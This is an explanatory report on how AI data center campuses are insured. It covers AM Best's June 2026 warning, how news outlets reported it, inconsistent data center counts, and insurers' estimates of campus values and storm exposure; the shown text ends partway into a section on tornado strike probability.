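# AM Best's 2026 Warning on Insuring AI Data Centers

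## How AI data centers are insured

In June 2026, AM Best, a credit rating agency that specializes in insurance companies, released a *Best's Special Report* on data centers. The agency described the insurance that AI data centers need as "beyond what the traditional property/casualty industry has previously experienced" and called on US insurers to develop new cover for these large and complicated projects.

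The property side of property/casualty insurance covers physical assets and the income owners lose when those assets are damaged, and the casualty side covers liability to other people. Data center owners have long bought both. AI data centers differ from earlier ones in their size and in the equipment they contain.

### What stands on a campus, and who pays for it

A hyperscale campus is a group of very large data center buildings on one site, usually serving one or a few big cloud or AI companies. Companies that run computing at this scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, are called hyperscalers.

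Amwins, a wholesale insurance broker, divides a data center into the shell (four walls and a roof), the "balance of plant" (cooling and power systems), and the IT equipment (servers, storage and network gear). The servers stand in racks in large rooms called data halls. S&P Global's rule of thumb is that the equipment, including cooling, costs three dollars for every dollar spent on the building.

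AI has changed what data centers contain as well as how large they are. A traditional server rack needs 5 to 15 kilowatts of power, while an AI rack can need more than 100, according to *Insuring AI* (2026), a study by Swiss Re, a large reinsurer. Air cooling is poorly suited to removing that much heat, so operators now pipe liquid directly to the chips. Some designs also put lithium-ion backup batteries inside the racks, which adds a fire hazard to a room that used to have few. Where a grid connection would take too long, developers build their own power stations, and perhaps 30% of planned US capacity could have generation on site. An underwriter (the person at an insurer who decides which risks to accept, and at what price) therefore has to consider water, batteries and sometimes a gas plant, all close to very expensive computers.

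Usually no single company owns an entire data center. Amwins describes a common arrangement in which a developer borrows against a long lease to a creditworthy technology company to build the shell and the balance of plant, and the tenant pays for the IT equipment. For example, Applied Digital leased a "Building 4" to the cloud company CoreWeave through a subsidiary in August 2025. *Data center construction*, a guide from the insurance broker Marsh, covers two other arrangements. A technology company may build and own the site itself, or it may build on someone else's land, usually for access to a power supply, then sell the finished building to the landowner and lease it back.

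A serious fire halfway through construction would hurt all these parties. The developer would lose the building and the rent it expected. The tenant would lose time, and any servers that had arrived. The contractor might owe penalties for finishing late, and the lender would lose collateral. Data center insurance is complex in large part because each party buys cover for its own potential losses or requires someone else to buy it.

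### From groundbreaking to operation

The main policy during construction is builders risk, which insures against physical damage to the unfinished project. It can also cover materials and equipment in storage or on the way to the site, though large shipments often have their own cargo policy. *Insurance Issues in Constructing Data Centers* (Adler, Iannone and colleagues, 2026) explains that the owner or the general contractor typically buys the policy and lists the other parties with a stake as insureds, including subcontractors and sometimes lenders. An "all-risk" policy pays for any physical damage that it does not exclude, while a "named peril" policy pays only for damage from listed causes. Because both require physical damage, neither will pay to redo a badly installed cooling system, although either may pay for a fire that the bad work starts. Builders risk also does not cover contractual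 penalties for delay, which the contractor must pay.

Delay in start-up cover is an addition to builders risk insurance that pays for income lost when insured damage delays opening. Suppose a fire destroys the electrical switchgear for a data hall eight months before the hall is due to open, and a replacement takes a year. Builders risk pays for the switchgear, and delay in start-up pays for roughly four months of lost rent. If the switchgear arrives late from the factory, neither pays, because there was no damage. Lenders generally insist on delay in start-up cover, according to Marsh, while technology companies that build with their own cash often do without it. Sedat Kunt, who leads Marsh's US builders risk practice, told the construction magazine *Engineering News-Record* for its article *Billions of Dollars in Data Center Construction Risk Is Uninsured* that lost rent on a hyperscale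 campus could in some cases almost equal the cost of construction.

Builders risk insurance ends on a fixed date or when the work is complete, and an operational property policy then takes over. Morgan Lewis' *The AI Data Center Boom* (2025), a law firm's guide for policyholders, lists fire, storm, earthquake, water damage and explosion among the causes of loss that such a policy can cover. An "equipment breakdown" extension adds mechanical and electrical failure. Operational property policies commonly exclude loss of electronic data.

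The property policy usually includes business interruption insurance, which pays for income lost while an insured cause shuts the site. Like delay in start-up insurance, it generally depends on physical damage. "Contingent" business interruption insurance covers income lost because of damage to another company's property, such as a key supplier's factory. Many policies exclude failures of the public power supply, so a blackout that stops every server on the campus may not be covered. A landlord can calculate its lost income from the rent in the lease. S&P Global Ratings' *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks* describes a hyperscaler's interruption risk as much harder to insure, because the cost of downtime depends on computing capacity, power use and links with other data centers.

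Liability insurance applies throughout, starting on the first day of construction. General liability pays damages the insured company owes for injuring other people or damaging their property. Professional liability covers mistakes in services such as design, and it can pay for purely financial losses. Adler and colleagues give the example of an engineer who miscalculates how much heat a hall will produce. The cooling system then cannot hold the temperature specified in the contract, and the owner demands millions to replace it. Because nothing has been physically damaged, only a professional liability policy could cover the loss. On big sites, the owner or general contractor often buys a single "wrap-up" program to cover the liability of nearly every firm working there.

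Liability policies mostly do not cover the credits that data center operators owe customers when they fail to provide the availability they promised. Insurance Times (2026) reports an estimate by the insurance firm Parametrix that a 45-minute outage at a data center with $144 million in annual rent could cost $24 million in credits, or two months' rent. Parametrix sells cover for these credits, so it has a reason to choose a striking case, but a lawyer interviewed for the same article agreed that ordinary cover for them is often limited.

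Cyber insurance covers data breaches, ransomware and attacks on computer systems. Aon's *Cyber Risk is the Weak Link in Data Center Construction* (2025) recommends buying it before a data center opens, because construction policies often don't cover cyber losses. Aon is an insurance broker, so it has a commercial interest in this recommendation. When a campus has a tenant, the tenant holds much of this insurance. For that reason, *Time to build* (2026), from the reinsurer Swiss Re's research arm, leaves cyber out of its estimate of data center premiums.

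A single accident can lead to claims on several of these policies. Covington (2025), another law firm, imagines a faulty building system that makes batteries overheat and explode, destroying racks of servers and cutting off the operator's customers. The vendor of the faulty system, the operator and the customers could each claim on a different type of policy. Their insurers may then disagree about who should pay, which depends on the policies' wording.

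### Why the servers usually have a separate policy

According to Kunt, most builders risk policies for data centers cover only the "core and shell". Once owners and tenants start installing computing hardware, that hardware goes onto a separate operational property program, even if construction continues around it.

The main reason is ownership. Amwins says insurance tends to follow the financing. The developer's loan pays for the shell and the balance of plant, while the tenant pays for the servers, so the developer has little reason to insure them. Adler and colleagues argue that server racks are best seen in property law as "trade fixtures", equipment that a tenant installs for its own business and can remove, so they remain the tenant's property even when bolted to the floor. Some developers sell only "powered shells", finished buildings with electricity and connectivity but an empty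 interior, and the tenant brings in its own contractors as well as its own servers.

This is a market custom that builders risk insurance doesn't require. Morgan Lewis treats processors and cooling equipment as property that a builders risk policy on a data center should protect, and a hyperscaler that builds for itself could insure everything in one package. Amwins expects more such packages as hyperscalers build more of their own sites. These packages would need much higher limits. Swiss Re puts the construction cost of the largest projects at over $20 billion and estimates that the chips and other technology can double it, so a policy on the building alone may leave out half the value on the site.

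The split between construction and operating policies causes the most trouble during handover. Developers open large campuses in phases, so one hall may be running customers' work while a crew is still welding in the next. Caroline St. Clair of Aon told ENR that a construction accident could damage a live hall and lead to claims on several policies at once. Amwins suggests keeping the first year of operation on the same policy, with the same insurers, as the construction period. Brokers have begun to sell programs that cover both stages.

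### How many insurers share one site

Total insured value is the full value of everything at a site that could be insured, whether or not anyone has bought insurance for it. The limit is the most that a policy or group of policies will pay for one loss. The limit may be close to the total insured value for an ordinary office building, but it is far lower for a hyperscale campus. "You can't really buy $20 billion insurance on a $20 billion project," Kunt told ENR.

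Owners instead buy cover based on the probable maximum loss, an engineering estimate of the largest loss reasonably expected from one event. Some insurers use a similar measure called estimated maximum loss. The estimate can be lower than the value of the whole campus because the campus consists of separate buildings, and a fire in one should not reach the others. Swiss Re notes that estimates for man-made accidents typically assume damage to one building or part of one. A tornado can cross several, so Kunt's team calculates a separate figure for tornadoes. Lenders have often asked for limits equal to the full cost of construction. Swiss Re Institute argues that they should accept the lower figure, as investors in petrochemicals and power generation have long done. The comparison is reasonable, but Swiss Re is a reinsurer and has an interest in not being asked for $20 billion in cover. The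 estimate is also a judgment about what is likely, so an actual loss could exceed it.

Even the lower figure is too much for one insurer, so a broker assembles a group. Swiss Re Institute describes the usual structure as a tower. The bottom is the retention, the first slice of any loss, which the owner bears itself or through a captive, an insurance company it owns. A primary layer of insurance comes next, followed by one or more excess layers, each of which pays only after the loss has used up the layer below. Several insurers divide each layer by percentage. One of them, the lead, typically proposes the wording and price, and the others decide how large a share to take. An insurer that wants to avoid small, frequent claims can take a share high in the tower, where claims should be rare.

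Insurers then pass on part of their shares by buying their own insurance, called reinsurance. A "treaty" covers a whole class of an insurer's policies under terms agreed in advance, while "facultative" reinsurance covers a single project. Reinsurance terms can restrict what an insurer offers. Amwins warns that some treaties limit how long a construction policy may run, while building times are rising from about two and a half years toward four or five.

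Sharing risk this way works well if each insurer knows its total exposure. Accumulation, the build-up of one insurer's exposure to a single event across sites, customers or policies, is easy to miss on these campuses. Swiss Re observes that separate insurance programs sometimes cover the building, the equipment and the power plant. An underwriter may take a modest share of each without noticing that they are at the same address.

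### An illustrative example: a $20 billion campus

This example uses invented figures. A campus has eight buildings worth $2.5 billion each, including contents and income, for a total insured value of $20 billion. Engineers judge that the worst likely fire would destroy one building and do some damage beyond it, so the owner buys coverage with a limit of $3 billion. The example assumes that one program covers everything on the site and that every loss comes from a cause the policies cover.

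The table covers two hypothetical losses, a fire that costs $1 billion and a tornado that wrecks more than two buildings and costs $6 billion. It gives the result for each without a deductible (the amount the owner must pay before the insurance starts) and with a $100 million deductible that leaves the $3 billion limit unchanged.

| Loss | Deductible | Owner pays | Insurers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
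| $1 billion | None | $0 | $1 billion |
| $6 billion | None | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $900 million |
| $6 billion | $100 million | $3 billion | $3 billion |

In the last row, the deductible doesn't change the total the owner pays, because the $6 billion loss is larger than the deductible and the insurers' $3 billion limit combined. The owner pays the first $100 million, the insurers pay the next $3 billion, and the owner pays the remaining $2.9 billion. If the contract instead counted the deductible as part of the limit, the insurers would pay at most $2.9 billion.

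Insurers could also divide the $3 billion into a primary layer of $500 million, an excess layer of $1 billion and a top layer of $1.5 billion, again with no deductible. The $1 billion fire would use up the primary layer and half of the excess layer, so an insurer with 10% of the top layer would pay nothing. After the tornado, the same insurer would pay its full $150 million, and if it had reinsured half of its share, its reinsurers would pay it back $75 million.

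The owner also has to find its $3 billion. A hyperscaler might pay from its own funds or through its captive, although a captive's money is ultimately its parent's unless the captive has bought reinsurance. A developer that has borrowed most of the cost of the campus may be unable to pay, which leaves the lender exposed to the loss. Recent financings have addressed this with guarantees from the project's sponsors, according to Swiss Re Institute, which names Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that have backed projects.

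An insurer can accumulate exposure to the same data center through separate policies. In this example, the servers could instead belong to a tenant with its own insurance program, and the insurer with $150 million at stake in the top layer could also have taken a $200 million share of that program. If the tornado exhausted both the layer and the program, the insurer would owe $350 million before reinsurance, under two policies that different underwriters may have signed for different customers.

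## What AM Best's June 2026 report says

AM Best published *Evolving Data Center Landscape Requires Insurer Innovation* on June 15, 2026. The press release is free but short, and the full report is paid, so most of the public detail comes from news coverage.

Besides rating insurers, AM Best publishes news and sells data about the industry, and it does business in more than 100 countries. Its best-known ratings grade insurers on their ability to pay claims. It also rates their debt. Around the time of the data center report, it gave an indicative "aa" (Superior) rating to $2 billion of notes that TIAA, a large provider of retirement insurance, planned to issue. Loan agreements and construction contracts often require insurance from companies that AM Best rates A- or better, so an insurer can lose business if AM Best downgrades it. Insurers therefore have a practical reason to care what the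 agency thinks of a new kind of risk.

The data center report is research, though, not a rating of anyone. The press release quotes David Blades, an associate director in AM Best's industry research and analytics department.

### The hazards and AM Best's reasons

The fullest public account of the report is Risk & Insurance's *Data Center Boom Creates Complex, High-Stakes Insurance Challenges* (2026). It gives AM Best's count for May 2026 as 4,287 US data centers, including 603 in Virginia and 461 in Texas, with 59% of the total in the top ten states. AM Best also repeats an estimate that one modern AI data center can use as much power as about 100,000 homes, and a projection from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, that data centers could use up to 12% of the country's electricity by 2028. Captive.com's *Data Center Growth Creates New Insurance Challenges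 and Opportunities* (2026) adds that AM Best considers the current wave of construction larger and faster than earlier ones.

AM Best then assigns hazard levels to the main exposures. It rates business interruption, commercial property and environmental liability as high, and cyber as medium to high. It rates none of the primary risks of building and running a data center as low. The press release omits these levels, but they appear in Risk & Insurance and in Insurance Journal's *AM Best: Data Centers Pose Risks Beyond What P/C Industry Has Experienced*.

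AM Best thinks business interruption may be the most consequential exposure for owners, partly because a damaged site can stay shut for a long time. Servers, precision cooling systems and power equipment are often made to order, and a site running AI at this scale loses a lot of income while it is shut. AM Best also expects "highly complex power outages" to become more likely, and it expects disputes over claims, including over when a project counts as complete. The completion date can decide whether the builders risk policy or the operational policy applies to a loss.

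The other part of AM Best's reasoning is that a failure at one data center can spread at once to other facilities, clients and services, while a fire in an ordinary commercial building mostly hurts the people in it. This is true, but it doesn't quite support the rating, because the owner's business interruption policy pays for the owner's lost income. If an online shop loses sales because its servers stopped, the shop bears that loss, and it may claim on its own insurance or sue the operator. Spreading failures are therefore a better reason to worry about accumulation and liability than to expect a huge business interruption claim from the owner. Connections can also reduce a loss, since an operator with spare capacity elsewhere may be able to move the work. The public accounts of AM Best's reasoning don't separate these effects.

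Commercial property gets its high rating because data centers concentrate expensive, specialized equipment that produces a lot of heat. *Data centers' insurance needs 'may be difficult to meet,' report says* (Frank, 2026) quotes AM Best on "unprecedented heat loads" that raise the risk of fire. Developers also compress construction schedules because a finished data center starts earning quickly, and AM Best fears that some will take shortcuts in soil testing, foundation pouring and waterproofing. Bad waterproofing could do much more damage in a hall full of servers than in a warehouse. The concern about shortcuts is plausible, but none of the accounts gives an example of a data center where this happened.

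For storms, AM Best relies on a March 2026 Swiss Re Institute study that found developers are putting newer sites in areas prone to hail and tornadoes. AM Best concludes that owners will need very high limits across their property programs, and that the largest global insurers, with the strongest balance sheets, will be essential to provide them.

The case for a high environmental rating looks weaker. Data centers use a lot of local water and power, and AM Best thinks residents or businesses who run short could sue for property damage. It also cites pollution from generators and other power sources. Insurers are used to pollution claims such as those from a leaking diesel tank. A lawsuit over scarce water or electricity is harder to fit into a policy, because general liability insurance covers injury and property damage, and a higher electricity bill is neither. The accounts name no such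 lawsuit. An underwriter might still rate the hazard high because courts could rule unexpectedly, but that rating wouldn't be based on losses.

AM Best's main point about cyber risk is that one attack could lead to claims for physical damage, lost income and a data breach. It describes "silent cyber", the uncertainty over cyber losses that a property policy neither clearly covers nor clearly excludes, as an acute concern for owners. For example, if hackers disable the cooling and the servers overheat, the owner may consider the loss a property claim while the property insurer considers it a cyber claim. It is not obvious from the accounts why cyber rates a little below the other three. One possible reason is that exposure to cyber claims, according to Insurance Journal, "may vary" from one data center to another.

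The press release also lists physical damage during construction, along with the delay in start-up cover described earlier, but no account gives a hazard level for it. The last item is about insurers' own investments. Insurers may have money in data centers through private credit (loans made outside the banks and public bond markets) or other financing, and AM Best urges their investment managers to watch for changes in technology, regulation and law that could hurt those investments.

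The levels are hard to use because the accounts don't define "high". It could mean frequent claims, a rare but enormous claim, or some mixture. An insurer could handle frequent small losses with a bigger deductible, but for a rare enormous loss it would need to take a smaller share of the risk or buy more reinsurance.

### An opportunity or a warning

The press release opens with the "considerable opportunity" for US insurers to develop new property and liability cover. It doesn't mention business interruption and power outages until the second paragraph, and Blades's sentence about the limits of the industry's experience comes in the third.

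Some publications kept that emphasis. Wells (2026) used the phrase in the headline *Data centre boom opens 'considerable opportunity' for US P&C insurers*. The Royal Gazette's *AI data-centre boom creates need for insurance innovation*, published in Bermuda, an insurance center, began with the prospects for new products. Captive.com's headline mentioned both challenges and opportunities. But most coverage led with risk. Frank's article for E&E News, an energy and environment news service, said data centers "could be a nightmare to insure". The headline of Intelligent Insurer's *Data centre boom outpacing insurer innovation warns AM Best* (2026) suggested that the industry was falling behind.

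The Insurance Journal headline changes the meaning of Blades's remark. Blades described the *coverage* that data centers require as beyond the industry's experience, and the headline applies this to the *risks*. Insurers have decades of experience with fires, burst pipes and tornadoes, but could still be new to selling several billion dollars of cover against them at one address. Testing Blades's statement would mean comparing the limits and terms that owners want with those that insurers have sold before, while testing the headline would mean looking for causes of loss that insurers haven't encountered.

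Blades also didn't say that insurers can't provide the cover. Frank comes closer to saying so, writing that AM Best's analysis "raises questions" about whether the industry can. Frank had some basis for this, since the headline quotes the phrase "may be difficult to meet", which isn't in the press release. The full report is therefore probably more pessimistic than the release. But "difficult" doesn't mean impossible, and AM Best's remark about the largest global insurers suggests that it expects someone to write the business.

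### What one reporter added

The gloomiest account of the report is *AM Best warns P&C insurers to rethink data center coverage* (Rosanes, 2026), in the trade publication Insurance Business. It mixes AM Best's findings with other material, and a quick reader could easily attribute all of it to the agency.

In the opening sentence, Rosanes cites "a new AM Best report" for the growth in US spending on data center construction from $1.8 billion in 2014 to $28.3 billion in 2024, but later attributes the same figures to Cleanview, a company that tracks energy and data center projects. Cleanview is also the source for a count of 565 operating facilities and 571 projects in the pipeline in December 2025. Rosanes names no source for a forecast that data centers will use around 8% of US electricity by 2030, which seems low next to the Berkeley figure that AM Best cites, up to 12% by 2028.

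Rosanes also reports that brokers have asked for $1 billion to $2 billion of business income cover for single large data centers. The figure comes from Andy Hendrix, an executive vice president at the insurer Westfield Specialty, who was describing requests from buyers' brokers. His remarks match those in *Why data centers are redefining property risk for brokers and carriers*, an interview by Snape in the same publication that doesn't mention AM Best. There Hendrix wondered whether the true exposure might be $10 billion, or less than the amount requested, and said that nobody fully understands the worst case yet. His account is useful and fits AM Best's view that business interruption may matter most, but it comes from one underwriter, and AM Best didn't collect it.

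Two stronger claims are harder to trace to AM Best. Rosanes writes that AM Best said insurers have "not yet fully priced" the risk in their data center investments, and ends with "a reckoning that AM Best says the industry can no longer defer". In its press release, AM Best says only that insurers "may have exposure" through such investments. Nothing like either claim appears in the longer accounts from Risk & Insurance, Insurance Journal, Captive.com or The Royal Gazette. Rosanes also bases the reckoning partly on natural catastrophe figures from the insurer MS Amlin and on the untested limits that Hendrix described, neither of which came from AM Best. Rosanes may have been paraphrasing a sentence in the full report, but without that sentence, the reckoning is best treated as the reporter's conclusion.

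The Wells article separates its sources more clearly. It also cites an outside figure, S&P Global's range of $20 billion to $50 billion for total insured values during construction on hyperscale campuses, but it names S&P Global in the same sentence and then says it is "turning back" to AM Best.

### Why one count is 565 and another 4,287

Cleanview's figure of 565 operating facilities and AM Best's figure of 4,287 data centers differ so much because they are counts of different things.

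The Royal Gazette reports that AM Best took its figure from Data Center Map, an online directory that dates from 2007. Data Center Map's *About our Data* says a facility must have at least ten cabinets (server racks) to be counted, and can be a whole building or just one or more rooms. Many listings come from operators, who use the site to advertise. The directory mainly covers cloud services and colocation, in which companies rent space for their own servers in someone else's data center. It includes only some of the hyperscale operators' sites, and even fewer of the sites that businesses and governments run for themselves.

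Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes searching developers' websites, investor filings, local news and state permits for backup diesel generators. These sources turn up big projects more readily than small server rooms. Cleanview's *Data centers in the United States* (2026) explains that Cleanview counts a building once, however many operators rent rooms inside. Ten "data centers" in a directory may therefore be a single building in Cleanview's count.

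Most of the press missed another difference, between data centers that are operating and those that aren't open yet. The Captive.com article describes all 4,287 as "operating", which is almost certainly wrong, because Data Center Map also lists sites that are planned or under construction. Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (2026) counted the two groups separately, using the same directory as of February 19, 2026. Virginia had 398 operating data centers and 287 planned ones, and Texas had 296 and 170. AM Best's May figures are 603 for Virginia and 461 for Texas. Virginia can't have opened more than 200 data centers in three months, so AM Best's totals must include sites that weren't yet open.

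*LDC Update* (2026), a post on the personal blog The Million Dollar Way, gives the directory's public count as 4,010 on February 17, two days before the date of Pew's figures. Pew's regional figures add up to 3,068 operating data centers. If the two sets of figures are comparable, nearly a quarter of the data centers in the public count were not yet running. If the same proportion held in May, about 3,300 of the data centers in AM Best's count were operating.

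Cleanview's own counts have also changed a lot. In June 2026, the month of AM Best's report, Cleanview (2026) showed 751 operating data centers. Construction Dive (2026) compared Cleanview's data from March 16 and August 24 and found a 124% rise in operating projects. The number of working data centers in the United States can't have more than doubled in five months, so Cleanview must have found sites it had missed, changed what it counts as a data center, or both. Its November page lists 1,419 operating buildings but only 555 operating campuses. In September, the insurance data company Verisk (2026) announced a database for insurers with details of the buildings at over 2,500 US facilities.

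| Source | Date | What the figure covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM Best, using Data Center Map | May 2026 | Facilities, some of them single rooms, probably including unopened sites | 4,287 |
| Pew Research Center, using Data Center Map | February 2026 | Operating data centers (sum of regions) | 3,068 |
| Verisk | September 2026 | Facilities with building-level information | Over 2,500 |
| Cleanview, cited by Rosanes | December 2025 | Operating facilities | 565 |
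| Cleanview | June 2026 | Operating data centers | 751 |
| Cleanview | November 2026 | Operating buildings | 1,419 |
| Cleanview | November 2026 | Operating campuses | 555 |

None of these is a very good measure for insurance purposes. In AM Best's total, a rented room with ten cabinets can count the same as a building worth billions of dollars on a hyperscale campus. The total shows that data centers are common and that many are in Virginia and Texas, but not how much property is at risk or how many sites are large enough to need the unusual cover Blades discussed. Cleanview's count of 129 campuses planned at a gigawatt or more is a better measure, although developers may never build some of them.

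### How AM Best reached its conclusions

The report appears to be a desk study. The site count comes from Data Center Map, the electricity projection from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and the storm finding from Swiss Re Institute. The comparison with 100,000 homes is attributed only to "one estimate". The public accounts mention no survey of insurers, no site inspections, and none of AM Best's own claims or premium data, although the agency sells data on insurers.

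None of the accounts contains a loss model, which would simulate fires, storms or outages and calculate what each would cost. They also give no probability or expected loss for any of the hazards. The full report could include some of this, but Risk & Insurance covered it in enough detail to mention foundation pouring, so it would probably have mentioned a loss estimate if the report had one.

The hazard levels are therefore expert judgments. They still have value, because people who study insurers for a living are well placed to see which policies one accident could affect and where the wording might fail. The law firm Bracewell had reached similar conclusions a month earlier in *Data Center Insurance Boom May Obscure Claims Difficulty* (2026). It warned that the failure of one electrical or mechanical system can cascade through a data center, and that equipment breakdown and property policies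 may leave gaps between them. But such agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because lawyers, brokers and rating agencies read one another's work and often start from the same few studies. For instance, AM Best's storm argument can't count as independent confirmation of Swiss Re Institute's.

AM Best's claim about scale would be the easiest to check. AM Best could have compared the limits that owners now want with the largest that insurers have provided for a refinery, a semiconductor plant or an airport. The accounts report no such comparison and give no dollar figure for the "very high" limits that AM Best expects data centers to need.

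## Values, hazard maps and modelled losses

Insurers, brokers and other rating agencies have estimated what a campus is worth, how often storms hit its location and how much damage a single event could cause.

### What a campus is worth

S&P Global Ratings expects some hyperscale campuses to reach total insured values of $10 billion to $30 billion for construction alone. By June 2026 its range for the construction phase was $20 billion to $50 billion, according to *Hyperscale data centres a growing but increasingly selective opportunity for re/insurers* (Wells, 2026). *Hyperscale data centres push beyond traditional insurance limits* (Captive International, 2026) reports that campuses "can extend" into this range, so the range describes the largest projects rather than typical ones.

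Most data centers are worth far less. S&P puts the world's roughly 11,000 operating data centers at over $2 trillion in total, or about $180 million each. New projects are bigger, and the average project insured by Zurich North America grew from about $150 million to $3 billion in five years, according to Risk & Insurance's *Data Center Insurance Capacity Strained as Average Project Values Surge* (2026). Insurance Day's *Aggregation is a growing risk for data centre insurers* gives the broker Aon's average for a campus as $3 billion to $5 billion. Aon also writes that most data center projects are still below $2 billion in insured value, which is compatible with these averages because a few enormous campuses can raise them. These figures mean that AM Best's remark about coverage beyond the industry's experience can't apply to most data centers.

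Estimates differ on how much servers add to the cost of construction. Swiss Re estimates that technology can double the value, which would take a $20 billion campus to $40 billion. Aon's *Building Bankable, Resilient Data Centers* says that processors, servers and networking hardware now often cost 1.5 to 2 times as much as the infrastructure, which would take the same campus to between $50 billion and $60 billion. S&P's ratio of equipment to building looks higher, at three to one, but it counts the cooling system as equipment.

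| Source | What the figure covers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| S&P Global Ratings | Construction of some hyperscale campuses | $10 billion to $30 billion |
| S&P, June 2026, in Wells | Construction of the largest campuses | $20 billion to $50 billion |
| Swiss Re | Construction of the largest projects, before and after technology | Over $20 billion, then up to double |
| Aon | Replacement value of campuses and portfolios | $10 billion to $50 billion |
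| Aon, in Insurance Day | Average campus | $3 billion to $5 billion |
| Zurich, in Risk & Insurance | Average insured project | $3 billion |

Aon's upper figure of $50 billion covers "campuses and portfolios", and Aon adds that the value is only sometimes at a single site. Swiss Re Institute also says an individual campus can reach $50 billion, but it cites Aon, so this isn't a second estimate. The Institute puts the cost of at least one actual campus, Meta's Hyperion, above $50 billion. Meta's campus in Lebanon, Indiana, at over $10 billion, is closer to what the Institute now considers normal for a large site.

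S&P compares the full value of data center campuses with the limits bought for the largest bridges and tunnels, which can require $5 billion to $10 billion. This mismatch makes data centers look several times larger than anything insurers have covered before. *Data Centres at the Core* (2026), by the law firm Clyde & Co, reports that developers want limits of $10 billion for projects worth about $30 billion, excluding the graphics processing units (GPUs) that do the AI computing. That limit is at the top of the range for bridges and tunnels. But Snape's *The coverage ceiling arrives for hyperscale data centers* cites Swiss Re's corporate insurance arm on a campus that needs $20 billion in limits for its buildings alone. The figures differ largely because developers buy limits up to a probable maximum loss, while lenders want the full cost of construction covered. AM Best's claim about scale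 is much stronger if developers have to buy the coverage lenders want.

Other kinds of projects are this expensive too. Swiss Re Institute lists the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant in Britain at more than $40 billion, the first phase of a Qatari gas expansion at $28.75 billion, and a chip factory complex in Arizona at about $165 billion over all its phases. These are construction budgets, so they don't show how much insurance anyone bought, but they suggest that insurers have seen this much value at one site before. However, developers have not previously wanted to build so many such sites at once.

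Spending by the hyperscalers suggests that values will keep rising. In March 2026 Swiss Re cited forecasts of over $600 billion in capital spending that year by five large technology companies, and estimated that about $450 billion of it was for physical AI infrastructure. Zurich's figure in May was about $710 billion. By September, Swiss Re Institute was citing more than $800 billion in AI-related spending by the five largest US hyperscalers. The three totals don't cover exactly the same companies or costs, so the increase is approximate. The money also goes to hundreds of sites around the world, and some of it replaces old equipment. Spending gives an idea of how quickly total values are growing, but it is a poor guide to what any one insurer could lose.

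### Where developers are building

AM Best's storm argument draws on a Swiss Re study of severe convective storms, which are thunderstorms that bring tornadoes, large hail or damaging wind. Swiss Re estimates that these storms caused $51 billion in losses worldwide in 2025.

The study used US Department of Energy figures for data center capacity in each county, measured in gigawatts of power demand and including operating, unfinished and planned sites. Swiss Re checked the storm history of those places in CatNet, its hazard-mapping tool. Over a quarter of the capacity was in places that average at least three days of large hail a year, based on 64 years of history. About 40% was in places with at least three days a year of tornadoes rated EF1 or stronger on the Enhanced Fujita scale, which runs from EF0 to EF5. The study's summary gives the tornado figure as "over 40%", but its main text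 and Swiss Re's later *Data centers* give it as around 40%.

This is a reasonable way to get a national picture, and Swiss Re describes its method better than the other firms do. But the Department of Energy warns on its website that developers may never finish many of the planned sites. Gigawatts are also only a rough proxy for dollar value. Texas and Virginia together have over 40% of current and future US capacity, by Swiss Re Institute's count, so the results depend heavily on where in those two states the campuses are.

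A more serious problem for AM Best is that the published percentages combine old and new sites, so they can't show a change over time. AM Best cites the study for the claim that developers are putting *newer* data centers in areas prone to hail and tornadoes. Swiss Re does say this, and explains it by the need for land and renewable energy. But it doesn't say what share of ordinary American factories or warehouses are in the same zones. If that share were also 40%, data centers would be more expensive than other property but no more exposed to tornadoes.

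Zurich has better evidence that construction is moving. It found that 64% of the data center capacity under construction in 2026 was outside traditional hubs such as Northern Virginia, in places like West Texas, Tennessee, Wisconsin and Ohio. The figure doesn't measure hazard, though. Some of the new places have more tornadoes than Virginia, but building away from an established hub also means that one storm at the hub can reach less of the total capacity. Swiss Re Institute points out that when one area refuses permits, developers build elsewhere, which can reduce or increase clustering.

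MS Amlin, an insurer in the Lloyd's of London market, counted projects instead of capacity. Actuarial Post's *51% of planned US data centres at risk of destructive storms* describes the analysis, which covered more than 670 US projects planned or under construction. MS Amlin classed whole states as high or low risk and found 320 projects, worth $670 billion, in states with a high risk of severe convective storms. States are very coarse units for this purpose, because two campuses in Texas can be hundreds of miles apart and still get the same grade.

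The published numbers also don't support the headline figure of 51%. The 320 projects in high-risk states are 48% of 670, and slightly less if the total is "more than 670". The error is small, but it changes slightly under half to "more than half". A 51% share would require about 342 projects in those states, or a total of about 627. MS Amlin may have left out projects with missing information, but the article doesn't mention this. The 51% is also unlikely to be a share of investment, because that would imply total investment of about $1.3 trillion, while the winter storm figures (27% and $440 billion) imply about $1.6 trillion. Artemis' *56% of planned US data centres are in catastrophe exposed locations* repeats both the 320 and the 51%.

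A bigger problem with MS Amlin's comparison is that its database probably contains only some of the existing data centers, which would greatly exaggerate the growth. MS Amlin values existing data centers in the high-risk storm states at almost $20 billion and suggests that future ones could be worth nearly 40 times as much. But Pew Research Center counted 296 operating data centers in Texas alone, which is surely one of those states. At S&P's worldwide average of about $180 million each, those would be worth over $50 billion.

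Allianz Commercial's *Data center boom ushers in a new era of infrastructure risks* (2026) gives the highest percentage, placing 79% of global data center capacity in areas with heightened natural catastrophe risk. In the Americas, 86% of capacity faces flood, wildfire or wind. The press release also gives the least explanation of its figures, and doesn't define "heightened" or describe how Allianz mapped the sites. Because the category covers about four-fifths of global capacity, it does little to help an underwriter choose between two data centers.

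A separate Texas A&M University study, reported by TechRadar, examined 2,660 US data centers and found 30% in tornado hotspots, 34% in hurricane hotspots and 29% in earthquake hotspots. MS Amlin put only 3% of planned projects in high-risk earthquake states. The two studies cover different sites and define their hazard zones differently, so both earthquake figures could be right.

| Study | What it counted | How it classed locations | Main result |
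|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Re | Existing and planned US capacity, by county | Days per year with large hail or EF1+ tornadoes | Over 25% in high-hail zones, about 40% in tornado zones |
| MS Amlin, in Actuarial Post | More than 670 planned or unfinished US projects | Whole states | 320 in high-storm states (48%, reported as 51%) |
| Allianz Commercial | Global capacity | "Heightened" catastrophe risk, undefined | 79% |
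| Zurich, in Risk & Insurance | US capacity under construction | Inside or outside traditional hubs | 64% outside |

### From a hazard zone to the chance of a strike

Swiss Re's conclusion that an EF1 or stronger tornado is "not improbable during a policy term" applies to a whole zone with three tornado days a year, not to a particular campus inside it. A tornado damages a narrow strip of land, so nearly all the tornadoes in a zone will miss any given site.

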